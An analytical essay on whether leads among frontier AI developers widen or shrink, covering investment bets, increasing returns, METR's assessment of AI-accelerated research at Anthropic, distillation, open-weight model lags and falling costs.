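The two companies were already negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Altman described it as a "research preview" that used existing technology, but it reached 100 million users within two months. Around the end of January, Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had reached its capacity of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. More compute would have brought in more customers almost immediately, as the loop requires. Microsoft invested $10 billion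 that month.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI three times, putting in $1 billion, then as much as $2 billion, then $10 billion, as OpenAI produced better models and a popular product. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion invested. But in court in 2026, Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported. He called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers and had to divert scarce compute from its own AI teams.

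### Why richer companies did not bet first

Other companies could easily have afforded GPT-3. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a blog post written soon after its release, puts the cost at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, so GPT-3 would have cost any of them less than 0.1% of that. Training it took only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go.

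Gwern's explanation in 2020 was that the richer laboratories did not believe in scaling. Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, preferred work that it could soon use in products. DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by using the brain as a guide, inventing one component at a time and enlarging each only once it worked. It had secure funding and had worked on that approach for years, so it had little reason to stake everything on another. Gwern argued that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own method, and so would have no regrets if scaling failed. This resembles Cabral's model of research races, in which a laggard can catch up only by choosing a different path from the leader.

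Gwern was an outsider who could only guess at what Google's laboratories were planning, but he wrote when GPT-3 was new and few people had taken much notice of it, so hindsight can't have shaped his account of why the laboratories held back. He was wrong to think that few organizations would change their approach. In a 2022 follow-up, he listed DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook among those that had turned to scaling, which he called "merely entry-stakes" in several areas of AI research.

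GPT-3 cost OpenAI $15 million, only 1.5% of Microsoft's first investment in the company. It was still a large bet because OpenAI had reorganized the whole company around the idea that scaling would work. A rival that spent the same sum on a side project would have risked almost nothing, and success would have raised its value by a much smaller percentage.

Timing makes no difference under Gibrat's law, but betting early on scaling was an advantage because it was cheap and few others were doing it. In 2020, the largest neural network in the world cost about $15 million. Two years later, several companies had similar models.

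### Reinvestment, outside money and size

AI companies grow by the same mechanism as fortunes in the models only if they reinvest their winnings, their percentage growth does not depend on their size, their luck differs from their competitors', and they bet their own resources. AI development only partly meets each of these conditions.

AI developers reinvest their revenue, but for years most of their money came from investors. Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, describes the change in a podcast interview, *Dylan Patel* (2026). He says OpenAI once lost money serving GPT-4 to customers, and the leading laboratories were still living on "venture-funded losses" at the start of 2026. Their own revenue has since paid for more of their growth. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar still lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside revenue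 as sources of support.

Between 2019 and early 2023, OpenAI's bet on scaling mainly gave it evidence that scaling worked, which helped it raise larger sums. Evidence is a less secure advantage than money because rivals can use it too. After GPT-3, other companies could use OpenAI's result to raise money for themselves.

AI developers often bet with other people's money. In 2019, Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of what OpenAI's investors had contributed. When OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers and chips in November 2025, its revenue run rate was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, more than five times that revenue. Google and the chip company Broadcom, which both profit from the project, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if payments stop.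 Most lenders for the chip purchase have Broadcom's promise and earn about 5.75% interest, while those without it, who are also later in line for repayment, earn 8.5%.

An AI developer can stake several times its revenue and leave part of the loss to lenders and suppliers, whereas a bettor in the wealth models can't stake more than they own and bears the whole loss. The developer's founders may therefore reasonably bet far more than the Kelly fraction of the company's own resources. Outside money also lets companies bet before they have won anything, as OpenAI did in 2019, so past winners have less of an advantage than they would in a casino.

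When a bet made with outside money pays off, the developer and its backers have to divide control as well as profits, which matters if the prize is influence. Microsoft's share of the contributions gave it an effective veto over OpenAI's major decisions, including changes to its structure. Microsoft's chief financial officer wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from selling it cloud computing. Even so, Nadella worried in 2022 that OpenAI would keep too much of the gain. He wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become the next IBM, which had helped Microsoft rise, while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

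The condition about size is harder to test because growth has come in bursts. You and Bye report that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold with ChatGPT and GPT-4, then threefold in 2024. They suggest that revenue jumps when models become good enough for a new kind of work, as happened later with programs that write software on their own. Gibrat's law allows for bursts if large and small companies are equally likely to have them. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, so the larger company does not always grow faster.

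A developer can increase its compute faster than the world does only while its share of the total is small, so its growth must eventually slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company in that position tripled its compute every year while the world total doubled, it would be using all of the world's AI compute in about five years. In another analysis, Epoch AI argues that larger projects also take much longer to go from planning to a finished product, and that investors facing such large sums will want to see returns before they commit more.

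### When all developers make the same bet

In the models of wealth, luck differs from person to person, whereas scaling would either work for every AI developer or for none. Between 2018 and 2020, few developers apart from OpenAI had bet much on it. In October 2020, five months after GPT-3's release, Gwern noted that no new model had exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a tenth as many as GPT-3 had. By 2022, several large laboratories had also bet on scaling, so further good or bad news about it affected them all (a common shock).

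In this example, two developers start with equal resources and make three even-money bets on scaling. Each time, they both win or both lose. The bold developer has a bet size of 0.5, and the cautious one has a bet size of 0.2. The table shows their final resources as multiples of what they started with, and the chance of each outcome if scaling pays off 60% of the time.

| Shared results | Chance | Bold developer | Cautious developer |
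|---|---|---|---|
| Three wins | 22% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Two wins, one loss | 43% | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| One win, two losses | 29% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Three losses | 6% | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The gap between the bold developer and the cautious one comes only from the difference in bet size. The bold developer finishes ahead only after three wins, when it has about twice as much as the cautious one. After three losses, it has a quarter as much.

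Shared luck also means that having more bold bettors doesn't make it more likely that one survives. The chance that at least one of five all-in bettors survives three rounds is about 70% if their luck is independent, but only 22% if they all win or lose together, and adding more bettors would not raise it. When several developers prosper after betting on scaling, their success is therefore roughly one favorable result and gives little evidence about whether each of them bet wisely.

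Some luck did differ between companies. Google had large language models by 2022, so the success of scaling can't explain why OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot. Friar writes that no one predicted how widely people would adopt ChatGPT. Its success looks more like the independent luck in the wealth models, although OpenAI's decision to release it also played a part.

A lead that comes only from a larger bet size can disappear quickly if the developer keeps betting as before. After three shared wins, one shared loss reduces the bold developer's resources from about 2 times the cautious developer's to 1.2 times. A second shared loss puts the bold developer behind, with 0.84 times its starting resources, while the cautious developer has 1.11 times its own.

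## The view that a lead in AI speeds up its own growth

Some economists and AI researchers expect that being ahead in AI would itself make a developer grow faster, an effect economists call increasing returns. A company with a small lead would then pull away from its rivals even if it were no luckier and took no larger risks. They therefore expect leads in AI to last longer than leads that come from luck or a large bet, which can disappear when the luck changes.

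### How a small lead widens

Suppose that two companies start at sizes 2 and 1 and grow by the same rule:

growth per year = 0.5 × sizeᵖ

If p is 1, growth is proportional to size. Both companies grow by the same percentage, so the larger one stays twice as large. If p is 1.5, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the square root of size, and a company that starts at size s reaches 1/(1/√s − t/4)² after t years. Companies that start at sizes 2 and 1 reach 4.8 and 1.8 after one year, and 23.3 and 4 after two.

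| Value of p | Ratio of sizes at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 5.8 |

When p is 1.5, even a 10% lead grows to 14% after one year, 22% after two and 51% after three. But the rule can't hold for long. It would make the company that starts at size 2 infinitely large in less than three years, and the company would run out of customers, chips or ideas before then.

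Milder increasing returns have much weaker effects. The model that Forbes and Grosskinsky fitted to British wealth corresponds to a p of 1.075, which would raise the ratio only from 2 to 2.1 in two years. For the compute feedback loop, OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 suggest a p close to 1.

The lead measured in time stays the same even when the ratio widens. With p at 1.5, the smaller company reaches size 2 after 14 months and then follows the same path as the larger one, always 14 months behind. The ratio rises because the leader grows by a larger factor in each 14 months. To extend its lead in time, a leader has to slow its rivals, for example by taking customers, researchers or chips that they would otherwise have had.

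### Training costs and market tipping

Korinek and Vipra argue on economic grounds in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that a few developers, or even one, could dominate AI. Their argument starts with costs. A developer pays a large sum to train a general model, smaller sums to adapt it to particular uses, and relatively little each time someone uses it. The more customers it has, the less the training costs per customer.

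Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion a year on training. Each charges $20 a year per customer and spends $10 of that on serving the customer. The developer with 200 million customers makes a profit of $1 billion a year, which it can spend on a better model. The developer with 100 million customers only breaks even. If both need to double their training budgets to stay competitive and neither gains customers, the larger one breaks even and the smaller one loses $1 billion a year.

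A market can therefore support fewer developers if training costs rise faster than sales. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They suggest that these costs are part of why some smaller developers stopped competing in 2024. Microsoft, for instance, hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. But better models also attract more customers, and Korinek and Vipra don't predict whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

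A general model also brings economies of scope, which are savings from using one product in many markets. The same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays. A developer that already sells it to programmers can adapt it for hospitals at little extra cost, while a newcomer that wants to sell only to hospitals may have to pay for a whole model.

Korinek and Vipra compare the AI market with those for search engines and social networks. In many such markets, a pioneer attracted many competitors, and they all lost money for years. Most then gave up, and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping. Large fixed costs and users' reluctance to switch contributed to tipping, and both are present in AI. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join, also contributed, but they are much weaker in AI. For example, a ChatGPT user gains little when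 someone else signs up.

The market had not tipped by the time Korinek and Vipra revised their paper. Their first draft, from September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. OpenAI still had many more users and much more revenue than its rivals, so its commercial lead had outlasted its technical one. This fits their point about users' inertia better than it fits the idea that a technical lead widens by itself.

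Some economists doubt that the gains from leading in AI are large enough to matter. Korinek and Vipra cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to economic growth over ten years. If he is right, they write, concentration in AI will have little importance in economic history.

### Data, researchers and chips

A popular model produces conversations that its developer can use to train the next one, which may then attract more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this loop real but not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can favor the company that is behind if the benefits of extra data fall quickly enough. A billion more conversations would double the data of a developer that has one billion, but add only 10% to the data of one that has ten billion.

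Gans distinguishes the data a developer needs to train a model from the data customers feed into it. He argues that access to training data mainly affects who can enter the market, while input data affects the cost and quality of existing products. Training data has become harder for new entrants to get. According to Korinek and Vipra, 79% of US news sites had blocked the programs that collect text for OpenAI. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, although developers increasingly use compute to generate artificial training data instead.

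Talent reinforces a lead in AI only as long as the leader can keep its staff. Researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of compute and skilled colleagues, so newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire them. Good researchers also find ways to train models with less compute, so the leader can do more with the compute it has. But researchers can leave and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best models only 17 months after he founded it.

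Some companies also control computing resources that AI developers need. Google designs its own AI chips, and Microsoft was for years OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warn that such a supplier could cut off a rival, though a company that both supplies computing resources and develops AI can also lower prices by removing a markup. This advantage belongs mostly to companies that were already huge before language models became valuable, so it doesn't necessarily help the developer with the best model. It could even help Google or Microsoft overtake that developer.

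### AI that does AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe one more source of increasing returns, which does not depend on customers. A developer with better models than its rivals can use those models to speed up its research and make the next model sooner. They call this the intelligence feedback loop. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, causing what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

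The loop widens a lead only if a developer's research effort grows faster than the effort needed for further progress. Suppose each doubling of a developer's capability multiplies its yearly research effort by 2ʳ and the effort needed for the next doubling by 2ᵈ. Then p in the growth rule for the two companies is 1 + r − d. If r is 1 and d is 0.5, p is 1.5 and the ratio widens as in the table. If d is larger than r, progress slows and the ratio shrinks, even though AI is doing more of the research.

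Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought has studied whether the loop could speed up without any growth in compute. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labor, the labor increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The second stage may be a bottleneck because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A thousand automated researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

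Some ideas bring large gains only at a large scale, which could also slow the loop. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson imagines a new model design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in very large ones. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would never reach the larger gain. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for self-acceleration, but only slightly, because he thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

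Anthropic has told investors that it intends to close this loop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the filing the company made in October 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. He describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The claim makes sense under increasing returns, because a developer that automated its research second might never catch up. But a company selling shares has reasons both to promise investors rapid growth and to warn them of every way it could fail.

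Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic also told investors it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when capabilities are improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

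### What METR found at Anthropic

Cotra's main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). She works for METR, which evaluates AI models, but did not take part in the assessment. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

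The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI.

Cotra calculates how much AI must have helped Anthropic's researchers if progress doubled. Capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently software uses it. If compute had provided 40% of the old pace and software 60%, software would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total without faster growth in compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She also assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of labor. The researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast, and because they would use up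 the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

Cotra writes that if this speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic suggests that a lead in research labor gives a much smaller lead in the pace of progress. With the 40–60 split, and ignoring the loss of easy ideas, a developer whose researchers work 10 times as fast makes progress 2.3 times as fast as before. A rival with a fivefold speed-up makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which is about three-quarters of the leader's pace.

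Davidson drew more cautious conclusions from METR's findings. They convinced him that better AI provides much more research labor than he had thought. They also count against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, in which extra labor barely helps without faster growth in compute. But compute could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and he concluded that the evidence on whether progress will keep accelerating "could still go either way."

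A change in training methods could also explain the faster pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared each developer's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic's pace jumped similarly in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's jump, because AI agents were still too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's jump could not be the same improvement a year later.

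METR thinks that other factors probably played a larger role than AI in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterward. A new training method should raise the pace once, while a feedback loop should keep raising it.

### OpenAI's loss record and Google's report

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the scaling formula that Gwern used in 2020 applied to this test, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 43 times as much compute. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

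In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Before this acceleration, OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw offers an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. This explanation fits the timing well. If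 it is right, the rapid fall should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas under self-acceleration it should continue.

The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own computer code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the result is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection to relying on loss alone and includes his company's loss curve.

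The sudden change in OpenAI's loss does not appear in broader measures of capability. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR researchers have proposed a hypothesis to explain this, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in its October 2026 safety report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon*. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The new model scored above the company's trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

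Korinek and Vipra cited the growing share of code that AI wrote at Google, already more than 25% in 2024, as a sign of the intelligence feedback loop. Google DeepMind's October finding suggests that this share is a poor measure of how fast research is moving. But in an interview a few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The situation may have changed by then, or he may have been counting any help from AI as self-improvement. The October finding is stronger evidence because it rests on an index the company had tracked over time.

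### Whether the gains stay with one developer

Faster research widens a developer's lead only if its rivals do not speed up as much. Gains can spread when researchers publish their methods or change employers, when rivals make the same discovery, or when a developer sells a model that other laboratories can use or copy.

Developers try to keep some gains to themselves. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Korinek and Vipra note that most laboratories published their research quite freely until ChatGPT came out and competition became fierce.

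But the lead has changed hands often so far. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Google DeepMind set a record in March 2025, lost it to OpenAI in April, regained it in November and lost it again in December. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's later jump let a follower catch up with OpenAI.

By October 2026, the three companies were close together on the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, and was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February. Google DeepMind therefore gained on Anthropic without any measurable speed-up from AI, in a year when METR thinks AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. This is strong evidence that any such speed-up had not yet given Anthropic a growing lead in the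 models it sold.

Revenue has not followed the pattern of increasing returns either. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. Increasing returns would have made OpenAI, then the larger company, grow faster than Anthropic.

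Anthropic's growth slowed after the company became large. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a pace that would slightly more than quadruple it in a year. He attributes the slowdown partly to its models comparing less well with those of OpenAI and other rivals.

A growing lead could still fail to show up in public scores and sales, because developers use unreleased models for their own research. A company could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one that is only slightly better than its rivals' products. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable tools and requiring companies to share research. Both measures would reduce the advantage a company gets from the intelligence feedback loop, but they could also spread dangerous capabilities.

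## The view that rivals catch up and leads shrink

A lead shrinks if rivals can copy the leader's work faster than the leader can do something new. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the fullest case that AI works this way. It responds to legal scholars who fear that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib accept that training the best model in the world costs an enormous sum. But they argue that training an equally good one six months later costs far less, so the leader can't keep others out for long.

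### Leads that decay

Suppose that two companies start at the same size, and that luck changes the ratio of their sizes every year. The yearly changes in the logarithm of this ratio have a standard deviation of 0.5. Without catch-up, they accumulate as they do for fortunes under Gibrat's law. After nine years the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, so a typical gap is about 4.5 to 1. (The gap is smaller than this about two-thirds of the time.)

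Now suppose that half of any lead, measured on the same logarithmic scale, disappears every six months. If nothing else happened, a company twice its rival's size would be 1.4 times its size six months later, 1.2 times after a year and 1.04 times after two years. But luck keeps creating new leads. If σ is the yearly spread, luck adds σ² to the variance of the log ratio each year. Catch-up reduces that variance at a yearly rate of (2 ln 2)/h times its current value, where h is the number of years in which half of a lead disappears. The two effects balance when

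typical gap in logs = σ√(h / (2 ln 2))

With σ at 0.5 and h at half a year, this is 0.30, so the typical gap settles near 1.35 to 1.

| Time for half of a lead to disappear | Typical gap after one year | After nine years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| One year | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Two years | 1.53 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Five years | 1.60 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Never | 1.65 | 4.5 | no limit |

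The companies also change places more often. When half of any lead disappears every six months, the leading company has only a 58% chance of being in front a year later. Without catch-up, the company leading after nine years has a 90% chance of being in front a year later.

An early win also soon stops mattering. Under Gibrat's law, a 50% gain on a rival would last, but if such gains have a half-life of six months, it shrinks to less than 3% after two years.

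### How followers learn from the leader

Goldstein and Salib's argument relies on diminishing returns to compute, which let a developer with far less compute come close to the leader. Training methods also improve, so a follower gets more out of each unit of compute than the leader did some months earlier.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

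When a developer publishes a method, or someone leaks it, followers don't have to repeat the failed experiments that came before it. A successful product also shows rivals which approach works. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. By the end of January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model, R1, that rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Employees who change jobs can also tell their new employer what failed at the old one.

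DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that wants to sell an AI assistant to hospitals can start from one of these instead of paying to train a general model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a leader's many users give it better training data. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, for which engineers build virtual environments where a model can attempt hard problems and check its answers. A follower can build these without any users. It still needs skilled engineers and a lot of compute, so the shift to reinforcement learning removes one advantage of size but not all of them.

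### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the responses. The weaker model learns from worked answers that its developer could not have produced. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal.

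On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

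If the US official is right, American developers could slow their rivals considerably by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect responses. If distillation is only one factor, blocking it would widen the gap much less, because rivals could still learn in other ways. The public evidence doesn't settle this, since it is mostly statements by people with an interest in the answer.

### Cheaper hardware

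Newer chips also help followers, because a developer that buys its hardware later gets more computing for each dollar. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But leaders buy new chips too, often more of them, and Chinese developers have far less access to the best ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

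### The falling cost of a given capability

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or about 47% a quarter. The estimate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracks the lowest cost of reaching particular scores over three years on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill such as chess.

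In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for math problems and 7- to 10-fold for games. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) varied much more, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

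Roodman and Bye warn that their numbers are not exact and that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. Readers of their newsletter added that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, and these costs probably fall more slowly. One reader suggested that investors have paid for part of the decline by covering AI companies' losses.

The cost of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If the early pace lasted for six months, a follower that reached the same score six months late could charge only about 12% of the original price.

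This makes old leads less valuable, but it doesn't necessarily narrow current ones. As Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, leading developers' own models also become cheaper at every level of performance, so open-weight models threaten them less than it might seem. In the science exam example, OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one. A fall in costs that helps all developers equally leaves their relative positions unchanged.

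### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag also roughly measures how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Most of the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the June figure from the scores of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The August figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

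| Date of estimate | Ability measured | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| June 2026 | General capability (one model, GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

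The later estimates are longer, but they measure narrower abilities, so they don't show that the overall gap has grown since May. Mantell and Stewart do report that it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the open-weight gap reopened in 2025 after closing briefly in 2024.

A lag in months can make a follower look closer than it is. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. By that June, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. The four-month lag Epoch AI reports corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its own index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress at that pace.

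The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or on very similar ones. They can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5.

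These lags provide a rough check on the decay model. If a leader advances at a steady pace and a follower closes half of any gap in h years, the gap stops shrinking at a lag of h/ln 2, or about 1.44h, because the leader then pulls away as fast as the follower gains. A follower with a half-life of six months would therefore stay about 8.7 months behind. Lags of 4 to 10 months correspond to half-lives of about 3 to 7 months, so the six-month half-life in the example is realistic for capability. Even with half-lives this short, followers never catch up unless the leader slows down or they find something new.

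The leading American developers are closely matched. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each one. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the top model to the fourth only 53% of the time. They would prefer it 61% of the time to DeepSeek's best model, which was 79 points behind.

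### Customers switch easily

A lead in customers might last longer than a lead in technology, since people dislike changing products. But many businesses use AI models through a programming interface, and switching models may require only a small change to their software. Services such as OpenRouter make switching easier by offering many developers' models through a single interface.

The payments company Ramp tracks which AI products its business customers buy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a company as an adopter if it pays for an AI product in a given month. A company that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $1 million, and the index leaves out free use and use outside the US.

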